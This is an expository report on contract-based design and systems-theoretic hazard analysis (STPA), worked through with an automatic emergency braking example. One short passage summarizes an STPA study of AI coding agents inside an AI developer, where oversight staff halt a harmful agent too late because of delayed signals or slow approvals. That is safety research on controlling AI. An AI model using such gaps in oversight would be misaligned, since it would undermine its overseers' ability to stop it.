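# Whether explicit environment and interaction models let contract-based design capture emergent hazards

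## Hazards, contracts and environment models

Contract-based design is a method for building complex systems out of parts that separate teams can develop and check independently. Engineers describe each part by what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return, then verify that these assumptions and guarantees are compatible. The method began in software, and engineers now also use it for physical systems that contain a lot of software, such as cars and aircraft power supplies.

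The sharpest critics of contract-based design are safety engineers who work from systems theory, the study of wholes whose behavior depends on how their parts interact. They argue that describing a system part by part is a poor way to find hazards, because many accidents happen even though every part meets its specification. Defenders answer that contracts can cover more than the machine, including other drivers, the weather and the person at the controls. A car that brakes automatically behind another car illustrates most of this disagreement.

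### A car behind another car

An automatic emergency braking system uses sensors to detect an imminent crash. It then applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. This description comes from the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule in which US regulators decided to require such systems on light vehicles.

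We can split the system into three components. Perception turns camera and radar signals into an estimate of the distance and speed of the car ahead. The controller turns that estimate into a brake command, and the brakes turn the command into deceleration. A component is any part of a system with defined inputs and outputs, so it can be a person or a physical process as well as software or hardware.

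A component's environment is everything it interacts with. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) count all the other components as part of that environment. The environment of the brakes therefore includes the tires, the road and the controller that sends the commands, and the brakes are part of the controller's environment.

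Whether the car hits the one in front depends on all of these factors together. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 30 meters apart, and the lead driver brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s², which takes 39 meters. The following car covers 12.5 meters during a half-second reaction delay, brakes at the same rate over another 39 meters, and stops 17.5 meters behind the lead car. If worn tires and a damp road limit the following car to 5 m/s² while the lead car still brakes at 8 m/s², the following car needs 75 meters to stop but has only 69, so it hits the lead car. The cars also collide if the road is dry and the following car can again brake at 8 m/s², but the lead car runs into a stationary truck and stops almost on the spot. The following car then needs nearly 52 meters to stop and has about 30.

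In general, as long as the following car brakes no harder than the lead car, the two stay apart if

d + v²/(2a) > v·t + v²/(2b)

where d is the gap, v the speed of both cars, t the reaction delay, and a and b the decelerations of the lead car and the following car. The other driver decides a. Only b has to do with the brakes, and even b depends on the tires and the road surface. A brake manufacturer can measure stopping distances on a test track, but has no way to test a set of brakes for "no collision". The position of another car is neither an input nor an output of the brakes, so the phrase has no meaning for them alone.

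*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. A loss can be anything people value, such as a life or the vehicle. In the example, the hazard is a gap too short for the car to stop in. This may not lead to a crash, since the lead driver may speed up again. But the car's designers have some control over the gap and none over the lead driver, which is why Leveson and Thomas put hazards inside the system boundary. They treat "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard, and warn that an analyst who starts from the brakes easily overlooks other things that can go wrong.

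Car industry standards define "hazard" more narrowly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which ties a hazard to "malfunctioning behavior", meaning a failure or a departure from the design intent. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. A companion standard, ISO 21448, extends the term to hazardous behavior of the vehicle as a whole and allows for incomplete specifications. Under the ISO 26262 definition, a crash in which every part did as its designers intended involves no hazard, which would largely settle this report's question. Leveson and Thomas's definition leaves the question open, so it is more useful here.

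An emergent hazard arises from interactions, and nobody can find it by examining any one component alone. The example contains one that does not involve the car in front. Suppose perception occasionally mistakes a road sign for an obstacle, at a rate its specification allows. The controller correctly commands a hard stop, the brakes correctly carry it out, and a truck close behind runs into the car. Engineers call this phantom braking, and Koopman and Widen list it among the ways an automated vehicle can avoid crashing into things and still endanger other road users. The gap to the vehicle behind is not an input or an output of perception, controller or brakes.

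### What each component assumes and guarantees

A contract is a pair (A, G). If the environment satisfies the assumption A, the component delivers the guarantee G. For the braking example, the contracts might be as follows.

| Component | Assumption A | Guarantee G |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The lead car is in view and in range, and moves within stated limits on speed and acceleration | The reported distance and speed are within a stated error and no older than a stated delay |
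| Controller | The reports have that accuracy, the lead car brakes no harder than a stated limit, and the brakes stop the car within a known distance | The brake command goes out before the gap becomes too short |
| Brakes | The command arrives intact, and the road offers at least a stated minimum of grip | From speed v, the car stops within a distance B(v) |

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) relies on a function like B(v), the minimum distance a given vehicle needs for an emergency stop, in its rules for keeping each vehicle inside its own stretch of free road. Perception is harder to specify because recognition systems always make some mistakes. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a software tool for computing with contracts, therefore defines the perception contract as a set of bounds on true positive rates, such as how often the system recognizes a pedestrian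 who is there, and the controller's guarantee also becomes a probability.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) uses the definition that a component meets its contract when it satisfies "A implies G". Once the assumption A is false, the component may do anything and still meet its contract. If the lead car hits a truck and stops within two meters, it breaks the assumption about how hard lead cars brake, and the crash that follows violates none of the three contracts.

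The contracts therefore leave three things to the world outside the car: how hard the lead car brakes, how much grip the road offers, and what else may cross the lane. Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2021) worked through nearly the same example with numbers in *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming*. In their version, the lead car never reverses and never brakes or accelerates harder than 9.8 m/s². The highway has a single lane, with nothing on it but the two cars. Road grip does not appear, because the equations for the following car put no limit on its deceleration. That is acceptable in a demonstration of a computing technique, but it would not be for a car on sale.

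Writing contracts down can also reveal hidden conditions. Narter and colleagues wrote them for an emergency-braking supervisor, for the vehicle's response to its commands, and for a prediction of the clearance ahead. In their model, which uses mostly illustrative numbers, a warning is active when an obstacle is within 15 meters. Beyond that distance, the supervisor lets the car move and may command a speed in m/s as low as a tenth of the distance in meters, so the command can fall below 2 m/s when the obstacle is nearer than 20 meters. The vehicle contract, however, assumes that a command to keep moving is never below 2 m/s. Neither contract looks wrong by itself. When the researchers' software combined the contracts, the result included a new assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 meters away whenever no warning is active.

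So a program took about a second to find an interaction that neither component description contained. It resolved the mismatch by adding a requirement on the environment that, taken literally, forbids any obstacle from ever being between 15 and 20 meters away. A car that creeps toward an obstacle will break that condition, so an engineer still has to notice the problem and repair one of the contracts.

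Dividing a safety goal among components can lose part of it without any such visible mismatch. In 2009 Black and Koopman derived safety goals for the subsystems of a semi-autonomous car from the goals for the whole car, then monitored both levels while the vehicle software ran. The subsystem monitors caught some violations of the system goals but missed others, so the subsystem goals together did not fully cover the system goals.

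### What verification proves

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A yes means that every behavior the two models allow satisfies the property. A no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. The verifier takes the models as given, and computing on them cannot establish whether real roads and drivers stay within them.

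An environment model is an explicit description of how the environment may behave, either as a set of behaviors or as a probability distribution over them. Sharf and colleagues used the set of all motions of the lead car within the limits given above. They required the following car to always stay at least two seconds behind. They gave perception a contract that allows up to 0.1 seconds of delay and a bounded amount of noise, and gave the driving component a contract with a small extra margin to compensate for the delay and noise. They then used linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, to find the worst violation that the assumptions permit. The maximum was exactly zero, so the contracts rule out any violation under these assumptions.

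That result covers infinitely many possible drives, which no road test could do. The researchers also simulated 100 drives of 90 seconds each, in which the lead car varied its speed between 25 and 110 km/h, braking and accelerating as hard as the model allowed. The headway held every time. But the simulated lead car was built to obey the assumptions, so these drives are no evidence that real lead cars obey them.

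One remedy is to widen the environment model so that it includes more behaviors than can really occur. A proof that covers the larger set also covers the real one, and Seshia and colleagues explain that this works well for device drivers and similar software. For cars, widening the model quickly makes the safety property harder to satisfy. If the lead car may stop on the spot at any moment, the following car in the example needs a gap of 52 meters at 90 km/h, compared with 12.5 meters behind a car that brakes normally. If a pedestrian may appear at any distance, no moving car satisfies the property. Seshia and colleagues expect such models to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. More fundamentally, they think it may be impossible in rush-hour city traffic even to list the variables a model would need.

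A setting like that is an open world, meaning that nobody can list its relevant objects, agents and behaviors in advance. Koopman and Widen apply the term to public roads. They write that developers tend to assume they can find and deal with enough of the dangerous situations before release. This assumption may fail if the dangers are heavy-tailed, with a great many that are each very rare. A team could then handle every situation it has recorded and still leave a substantial risk on the road.

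### Where the two sides part

*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) attributes safety failures in systems built from components mostly to unanticipated interactions. Some of these run along a pathway that nobody expected. For instance, if the brake pump drew so much current that the camera restarted, the pump would affect the camera through a power supply that appears in none of the three contracts. Others are unexpected behavior along a familiar pathway, as when the lead car stops dead.

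Sometimes a requirement is missing. In his slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby considers a system that fails because of a property nobody thought about, even though engineers have verified its components and every property they required of the whole. The phantom-braking crash fits this description if the designers required only that the car not hit what is in front of it.

Few people on either side would deny any of this, but they disagree about what engineers can do about it. One side holds that the dangerous interactions are the ones specifications omit, and that more detailed specifications will still omit them. The other side holds that engineers can include these interactions by modeling the environment and the people in it as explicitly as the machine.

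The literature contains three developed positions. Systems theorists such as Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argue that losses come increasingly from interactions among components that all work as designed, so engineers must analyze and control the system as a whole, including its operators and managers. Advocates of contracts reply that the environment and the human controllers can also be components, with assumptions and guarantees that engineers can check against those of the machine. A third group, which includes Rushby as well as Seshia and colleagues, would start from the system and work out the weakest assumptions under which it is safe. Seshia and colleagues would then have the system monitor those assumptions while it runs.

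## The systems-theory case that accidents arise between components that meet their specifications

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bases her argument on accidents in which nothing broke. One example from Leveson and Thomas concerns rental cars on Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. A car parked on a moving ferry moves with its engine off, so the device disabled the cars, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks came. The device met its specification, and nothing was wrong with the ferries.

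A 2012 accident in Moscow had worse results. A Tupolev aircraft landed so softly in a crosswind that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trigger. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

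Leveson made the general case in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM. According to a later article in the same journal on certifying safety-critical systems, the most common type of accident involving software is one in which every component satisfies its requirements. Most certification standards still rely on methods from the age of electromechanical equipment. Fault tree analysis works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the ways each part can fail. Neither method has an obvious way to represent the ferry case, in which no part failed.

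### Safety as control

Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. To choose the right command, the controller needs a process model, an internal picture of the process's state. In her column, Leveson identifies a wrong process model as the most common cause of unsafe commands. For example, a person or computer driving a car will not brake for a pedestrian they have not detected.

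The Moscow accident involved two wrong process models. The aircraft's logic treated the plane as still in the air, while the pilots believed the reversers were about to open. Each response was reasonable given the model behind it, but together they drove the aircraft off the runway.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a missing requirement can leave software with a false picture of the system's state. Sensors on the lander's legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs produced false signals. Leveson and Thomas write that engineers expected these signals but that nobody put them in the software requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 meters above the surface.

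### Requirements, proofs and simulations

The 2020 column makes three claims about how engineers check software, and they are not equally well supported.

The boldest claim is that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Of the hundreds of software-related accidents Leveson has seen, "none have involved erroneous implementation of correct, complete, and safe requirements". This is a demanding standard, because when a program does something dangerous, one can nearly always say that a more complete requirement would have ruled it out. A coding error can therefore easily be classified as a requirements error.

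Accident reports also leave out accidents that were prevented. Suppose a project starts with 100 dangerous flaws, 60 in the code and 40 in the requirements, and each would cause one accident. If testing and verification remove 59 of the coding errors and none of the requirements flaws, investigators will trace 40 of the remaining 41 accidents to requirements. They could truthfully report that coding errors caused almost none of the accidents, even though checking the code prevented 59.

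The systems-theory answer is that something other than formal verification probably removed the coding errors. The certification article quotes Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, who said in 1996 that programs had grown well beyond the scale that such methods could comfortably handle. Even so, he said, failures nearly always came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. If he was right, ordinary testing and review had kept coding errors mostly under control, which is a good reason to doubt that more proofs about code would prevent many of the accidents that still occur. It is a weaker argument against contracts, because they are a way of writing requirements and checking them against one another.

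The systems-theory case holds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other. Few verification researchers would disagree, since their tools take the models as given. Leveson adds that no complete discrete mathematical model of a complex physical system exists, and the certification article extends this to the people who operate the system. But an incomplete model can still be useful. The proof by Sharf and colleagues about one car following another left out road grip but still ruled out every violation within its stated assumptions.

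A more practical objection in the certification article is that formal languages make requirements harder for outside experts to review, and a brake specialist or a pilot may be the one to notice a missing requirement. But Narter and colleagues needed formal contracts to expose the hidden condition on obstacles between 15 and 20 meters away. Formal notation seems to help reveal conflicts between written requirements but make missing ones harder to find.

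Leveson's third claim is that simulation shows only that engineers have handled the things they thought of. She points out in her column that autonomous cars went through billions of simulated cases and still had accidents as soon as they drove on real roads. This proves that simulation was not enough, but not how many accidents it prevented. Her claim is probably too strong if it means that simulation cannot surprise engineers, because the makers of a simulator choose ingredients such as trucks, rain and pedestrians without picturing every combination. A weaker version holds, because a simulator cannot produce an influence that nobody put in. For example, a simulator without ferries would never have shown the anti-theft device disabling a parked car at sea.

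### STPA on the braking car

Leveson and her colleagues instead offer a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps, which we can apply to the car with automatic emergency braking.

The losses are injury and damage to vehicles. The hazards are the two described earlier, phantom braking and a gap too short to stop in. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, for example that the car must always keep a gap long enough to stop in.

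The **control structure** is a diagram of controllers, commands and feedback. The driver is at the top, with the emergency-braking controller below, then the brakes and engine. Commands run downward. The driver can press either pedal or switch the system off, and the controller can apply the brakes. Feedback runs upward, including distance and speed to the controller and a collision warning to the driver. Analysts also write down each controller's responsibilities and the information it needs to carry them out. This alone sometimes exposes a fault, such as a controller that must make a decision without the feedback it needs.

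A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give a needed command, give one when it should not, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep one up for too long or too short a time. In the car, for example, it is unsafe for the controller not to order braking when a stationary truck is ahead and the gap is close to the stopping distance. The context is essential because in most situations the car should not brake.

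**Loss scenarios.** Analysts then look for reasons why the controller might behave this way. Here are two:

- Perception discards radar echoes from stationary objects, because many of them come from road signs and the designers wanted to avoid phantom braking. A truck stopped in the lane is also a stationary object. The controller's process model shows an empty road, so it does nothing.
- The controller detects the truck and sounds the warning. The startled driver steps on the accelerator. The designers had decided that pressing the accelerator means the driver intends to overtake, and that the controller must then give way. The distance is correct, but the controller has a wrong picture of the driver.

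Both can happen when every component meets its specification. Each scenario leads to a new requirement, for instance that pressing the accelerator just after a warning must not cancel emergency braking. The last step also covers correct commands that do not have the intended effect, such as full braking with worn tires on a damp road.

The three contracts given earlier for this car's perception, controller and brakes do not mention the driver. An engineer could add a contract for the driver, but nothing in the other three would prompt anyone to do it. The most useful thing about STPA may be that it includes the driver near the start of the analysis and applies the four questions to the driver's commands as well.

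### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found, plus many more, and needed much less time and far fewer resources. In some cases the analysts had not been told about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. Such blind tests partly answer the objection about accident reports, because the analysts could not work backward from the outcome. However, the published comparisons are less favorable to STPA than this summary suggests.

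Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. The groups had two hours of training per method and two hours for each analysis. The researchers then counted the software safety requirements in the nine final reports.

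| Method | Mean share of all reported requirements | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 88 |

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for STPA against FMEA and p = 0.001 for STPA against fault trees). STPA also took longer, so its lead over FMEA shrinks from 36 percent to about 10 percent when measured per minute of work. However, the STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit and might have found more requirements with extra time.

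The measure itself is a bigger problem. The three shares add up to exactly 1, so either no requirement turned up under two methods or the researchers counted duplicates separately. In the first case, the STPA groups missed more than half of the requirements that somebody found. In the second, the shares measure how much each group wrote down, not whether STPA found requirements that the other methods missed. The researchers also had no independent list of the true hazards to compare against.

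Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, did match the findings one by one, on a forward collision avoidance system with automatic braking that closely resembles our example. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. Eight of the FMEA hazards had no counterpart in the STPA analysis, and 11 of the STPA hazards had none in the FMEA. (The paper's summary gives 9 for STPA, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two from FMEA.)

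On this system, STPA missed some hazards that FMEA found. One was a failure of the switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the joint-highest risk ranking in the FMEA. This switch is a handover between a machine and a person, where systems theorists would expect STPA to do well. Neither analysis identified any human-error hazards. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves too little human input, but the example of the startled driver above shows that at least one such hazard existed.

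STPA explained causes in more detail than FMEA, including delayed or corrupted communication between parts, and only STPA found component-interaction hazards that the other method missed. These counts are weak evidence because one person did each analysis. The comparison may also have favored FMEA, whose analyst had 20 years in industry, while the STPA analyst had at most five years of experience in the field.

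Together, the two studies support using STPA alongside older methods but give little support for using it alone. Sun, Li and Zio (2022) also considered combining methods in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, after comparing the four on automatic emergency braking.

### Thousands of requirements

A thorough STPA can produce more requirements than a team can use. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that analyzing a helicopter operation or the whole system around an autonomous vehicle yields up to a few thousand. Some of these are duplicates, and others are not specific enough to act on.

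Chen and colleagues therefore built a ranking system and tried it on electric air taxis with the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Experts score each requirement, with 40 percent of the weight on the type of remedy (removing a cause scores highest) and 30 percent on whether existing regulations already cover the problem. Cost and implementation time get 15 percent each, with cheaper and quicker measures scoring higher. The researchers randomly vary the scores to test the ranking's stability, then combine the ranking with a separate priority for the unsafe control action behind each requirement.

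Some such ranking is unavoidable with thousands of items, but it means that finding a hazard does not guarantee that anyone will deal with it. An expensive fix for a rare interaction could stay near the bottom of the list for years, and after an accident the records would show that the analysis had found the hazard.

### The control structure is a model too

The control structure is itself a model, and there is no proof that it includes every relevant controller and influence. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is reasonable as a claim about how a given command can go wrong, but it does not extend to commands missing from the diagram.

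They also say that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relations, such as two parts being close together or fire spreading between them. The earlier example of the brake pump that restarts the camera by drawing too much current involves a relation of this kind. Similarly, in a 2013 aircraft incident, a battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered the valves for directing smoke out of the cabin. STPA could still lead an analyst to such a connection, because in the last step the analyst asks why feedback might be missing or a command might have no effect, but the analyst may not think of the power supply.

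Recent work on AI shows that the hazards an analysis finds depend on which parts of the system, and of its development, the analyst models. In end-to-end driving, developers train the whole chain from sensors to driving commands together. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary STPA misses hazards from biased data or poorly chosen training goals, because it treats such a system as a single black box and looks only at its operation on the road. *UniSTPA* extends the diagram to cover data collection, training and verification, and divides the driving model into perception, navigation and planning. Applied to a highway driving function, the extended analysis found unsafe actions by the car and also by developers, such as leaving gaps in the scenes used for training.

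Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to AI coding agents inside a company that develops advanced AI. Their control structure has three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent itself. In one unsafe control action, the safety staff order an agent to stop only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen without a faulty component, as in one scenario where the warning signal is stuck in a queue and another where the staff see the problem but their approval procedure takes too long.

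The researchers worked from public documents and call their results exploratory. They write that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make analysts' judgments visible but do not eliminate them.

Systems theorists give much the same answer to the general objection. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argues that fault trees also depend on a model, but that it usually exists only in the analyst's head, where nobody else can check it for gaps. His example is a real fault tree for aircraft collision avoidance that omits the possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice an alert. A control structure is written down, so a pilot or a mechanic can object to it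 and the analysts can revise it as they learn more. Thomas has also tried to make the later steps of STPA more systematic. The 2012 report gives STPA a formal structure and derives formal requirements from it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) aims, among other things, to provide a way to check whether a set of scenarios is complete and find the gaps.

This argument defends STPA well against fault trees but less well against contracts, because an explicit environment model is also written down and open to criticism. If STPA may start from an incomplete model and improve it, it is hard to see why verification may not do the same. STPA's control structure has the advantage of including people and organizations from the start, but engineers cannot run it or compute with it. A program can search a set of contracts for contradictions, though only among the things that somebody has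 specified.

Both kinds of model can also become outdated. The certification article observes that almost all accidents follow some kind of change, and that systems often drift toward higher risk while in use. It recommends that engineers record their assumptions about the system and its environment and watch for leading indicators, early signs that an important assumption no longer holds. For the braking car, one such sign might be more drivers pressing the accelerator when the warning sounds.

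## The contract case for modeling the environment and the controllers as components

Advocates of contracts can accept nearly all the accidents that systems theorists cite and still reject the theorists' conclusion. They can say that the braking car's contracts left out the startled driver who steps on the accelerator only because nobody had written a contract for the driver. In *Contract Theories*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015) treat the environment as a component, though often one that the designers do not yet know.

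The symmetry of contracts also makes it natural to model the environment as a component. In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) swap a contract's assumptions (A) and guarantees (G) and call the result the "environment view" of the same contract. What the brakes assume about the road is what the road must provide, so every assumption is already part of a specification for something outside the machine. Incer and colleagues also agree with the critics about the problem. To illustrate how hard it is to put systems together, they quote a warning about accidents that arise in the interactions among electromechanical, digital and human components. They propose writing those interactions down in a form that allows calculation.

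### From program proofs to supplier contracts

The idea of contracts began with proofs about programs in Floyd–Hoare logic, which attaches two conditions to a piece of code, one that must hold before it runs and one that will then hold when it finishes. This works for a program that multiplies two matrices and stops, but a brake controller keeps running, and its surroundings react to what it does. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes how Francez and Pnueli extended this style of reasoning to programs that run in cycles. Pnueli later expressed assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". Abadi and Lamport then showed how to combine specifications that divide responsibility between a component and its environment.

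Engineers took up the idea largely because of suppliers. Werner Damm observed that teams in different companies design the parts of a complex system, and listed what disrupts their work, including unspecified assumptions and hidden dependencies. He proposed "rich components", whose specifications also include assumptions about their context and the designers' confidence in each one. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, then set out the mathematics for a project on design by distributed teams. Damm and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli later wrote a monograph, *Contracts for System Design*, with others.

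This origin matters for the dispute about hazards because a carmaker can reject a part that doesn't meet its guarantee, and the supplier can redesign it, but the carmaker can't reject or redesign drivers or the weather. A contract for a driver is a prediction about what people do, and it is only as reliable as the evidence behind it.

### The algebra

We choose a set of variables V, such as the gap, the speed and the brake command. A behavior gives every variable in V a value at each moment. A component M is the set of behaviors it can show. Connecting two components M₁ and M₂ leaves only the behaviors that both allow, M₁ ∩ M₂. The assumption A and the guarantee G are also sets of behaviors over V.

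Given a contract (A, G) with assumption A and guarantee G, Incer and colleagues call a component E a legal environment if E ⊆ A, meaning that everything E can do lies within the assumption. They call a component M an implementation if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that whatever M does while the assumption holds lies within the guarantee.

The guarantee only matters while A holds, so we can add every behavior outside A to G without changing which components satisfy the contract. The enlarged guarantee is G ∪ ¬A, the union of G and the behaviors outside A, and a contract with this guarantee is in canonical form. Nuzzo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, in *A Platform-Based Design Methodology with Contracts and Related Tools for the Design*, give the example of an amplifier that must double any input between −1 and 1. An amplifier that doubles every input is an implementation, and so is one that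 doubles inputs in this range but always keeps its output between −2 and 2. The canonical guarantee covers both because it requires only that the output be twice the input or that the input be outside the range.

With contracts in canonical form, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. This means that (A, G) allows every environment that (A′, G′) allows and guarantees at least as much. If new brakes stop the car in 35 meters instead of 39 on the same roads, their contract refines the old one, so an engineer can install them without repeating the proof for the whole car.

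Composition gives the contract of two connected components:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined system guarantees both G₁ and G₂. Its assumption A is the largest set of behaviors for which A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂; that is, the outside world and each component must together satisfy the other component's assumptions. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) in A removes assumptions that the components already satisfy for each other.

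Nuzzo and colleagues illustrate this with a producer that guarantees a positive number y and a consumer that assumes y is positive. The guarantee satisfies the assumption, so the pair works in any environment. *Pacti* gives an example in which the first component's guarantee is not enough. One buffer accepts inputs up to 2 and never outputs more than it receives. It feeds a second buffer that accepts only inputs up to 1. The pair therefore needs an input of at most 1, a limit on the environment that neither buffer's contract states.

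If a contract has the form "A implies G", a crash after a broken assumption does not violate it. Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, avoid this problem by treating the assumption as a requirement in its own right, so a design is wrong if a component's surroundings do not satisfy its assumption. Their tool, OCRA, checks that each part's assumption follows from the other parts, the connections and the system's own assumption. They tried it on an aircraft wheel brake that must respond to the pedals within 10 time units, provided that two redundant pedal signals always agree and there is never more than one fault. OCRA found details missing from the contracts that other researchers had published for this brake.

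### Composing the braking car

Both cars again travel at 25 m/s. Let d be the gap between them when the lead car starts to brake, and let L and F be the distances the lead and following cars travel from then on. The cars stay apart if F < d + L. The machine's contracts, now with numbers, are as follows.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The lead car is in view | A report that the lead car is braking arrives within 0.2 s |
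| Controller | The report arrives within 0.2 s | The full brake command goes out within another 0.3 s |
| Brakes | The command arrives within 0.5 s, and the road allows a deceleration of 8 m/s² | The car stops within 39.1 m of the command |

Perception's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption, and the two delays add up to the 0.5 seconds that the brakes allow. The car travels 12.5 meters during the delay, so the composed system guarantees F ≤ 12.5 + 39.1 = 51.6 meters. It still assumes that the lead car is in view and that the road has enough grip.

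"No collision" does not follow yet, because no component controls d or L. In contract algebra, the quotient operation takes the contract wanted for the whole system and the contract of the existing parts, and returns a specification for whatever is missing. Software can also derive assumptions automatically from a safety goal. Here the missing part must ensure d + L > 51.6. With a gap of 30 meters, the lead car must take more than 21.6 meters to stop, so it may decelerate at up to about 14.5 m/s², which is harder than any ordinary car can brake.

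Now we add the lead driver as a component that guarantees to brake no harder than 8 m/s². This makes L at least 39.1 meters, so d + L is 69.1 meters and the cars stop 17.5 meters apart, as before. But the driver can meet this guarantee only if the lane ahead is clear for 39.1 meters, so the contract must assume this. If a stationary truck stops the lead car within 2 meters, d + L falls to 32 meters and the cars collide. The first composition contained a limit that the truck would break but did not model the truck or the lane ahead of the lead car, while the new one states the condition under which the limit fails.

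The human supervisor is the driver of the following car. The driver's inputs include the collision warning and the view of the road, and the outputs include both pedals. The designers built the controller to give way to the accelerator signal, so it actually guarantees only that it will send the full brake command and keep it on unless the driver presses the accelerator.

Suppose the car has braked for half a second and slowed to 21 m/s when the startled driver presses the accelerator for one second. Even if the car only holds that speed, it travels an extra 21 meters before the brakes come back on. F rises to 72.6 meters, which is more than 69.1, so the car hits the one in front.

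The first composition could not reveal this hazard because the accelerator was not among its variables. The composition with the driver leaves an extra assumption that no component guarantees, which is that the driver does not hold the accelerator down for longer than about 0.8 seconds. In that time, the car would use up its 17.5-meter margin. STPA had already identified the same hazard, and the contracts add the time limit.

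However, the hazard appears only because the driver's contract allows the wrong pedal. If the engineer had written "after a warning, the driver brakes", which looks reasonable in a specification, the composition would have passed the check and the hazard would not have appeared in the analysis. A supplier can test whether brakes stop a car in 39.1 meters, but finding out how many startled drivers press the accelerator requires data on drivers. The guarantee could also be a probability, as in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017), but that probability would still have to be estimated from such data.

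### When two components rely on each other

Adding people to the model also adds feedback loops, since the car's warning affects the driver and the driver's use of the pedals affects the car. Using each component's guarantee to discharge the other's assumption is then circular reasoning, which is sometimes valid.

Two automated cars are driving side by side. Each car's contract guarantees that it will be in its own lane at the next time step if the other has stayed in its lane so far. Both start in their lanes. If both have stayed in their lanes through step n, both guarantees apply at step n + 1, so neither car can be the first to leave. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses related contracts, in which a component may assume A at every time step and must deliver G at every time step.

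The argument depends on the one-step delay. Without it, each car would have to keep to its lane only at instants when the other does, so both could swerve at once without breaking either contract.

Circular reasoning fails more easily for promises that something will eventually happen. Suppose the emergency-braking system adds force once the driver brakes, and the driver, who has come to trust the system, brakes once the system does. The system's contract assumes that the driver will eventually brake and guarantees that the system will. The driver's contract assumes that the system will eventually brake and guarantees that the driver will. If neither ever brakes, the car drives into the one ahead, yet neither contract is broken because neither assumption was met. It is therefore a mistake to cross out both assumptions because each matches the other contract's guarantee, and conclude that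 the car brakes.

This mistake comes from matching guarantees to assumptions by eye, and using the composition formula avoids it. The formula gives a combined guarantee that x and y are both true or both false, and a combined assumption that at least one of them is true. Nothing outside the car can ensure that the assumption holds, because the driver controls x and the system controls y. The two contracts are therefore incompatible under the test that Nuzzo and colleagues apply when components control their own outputs.

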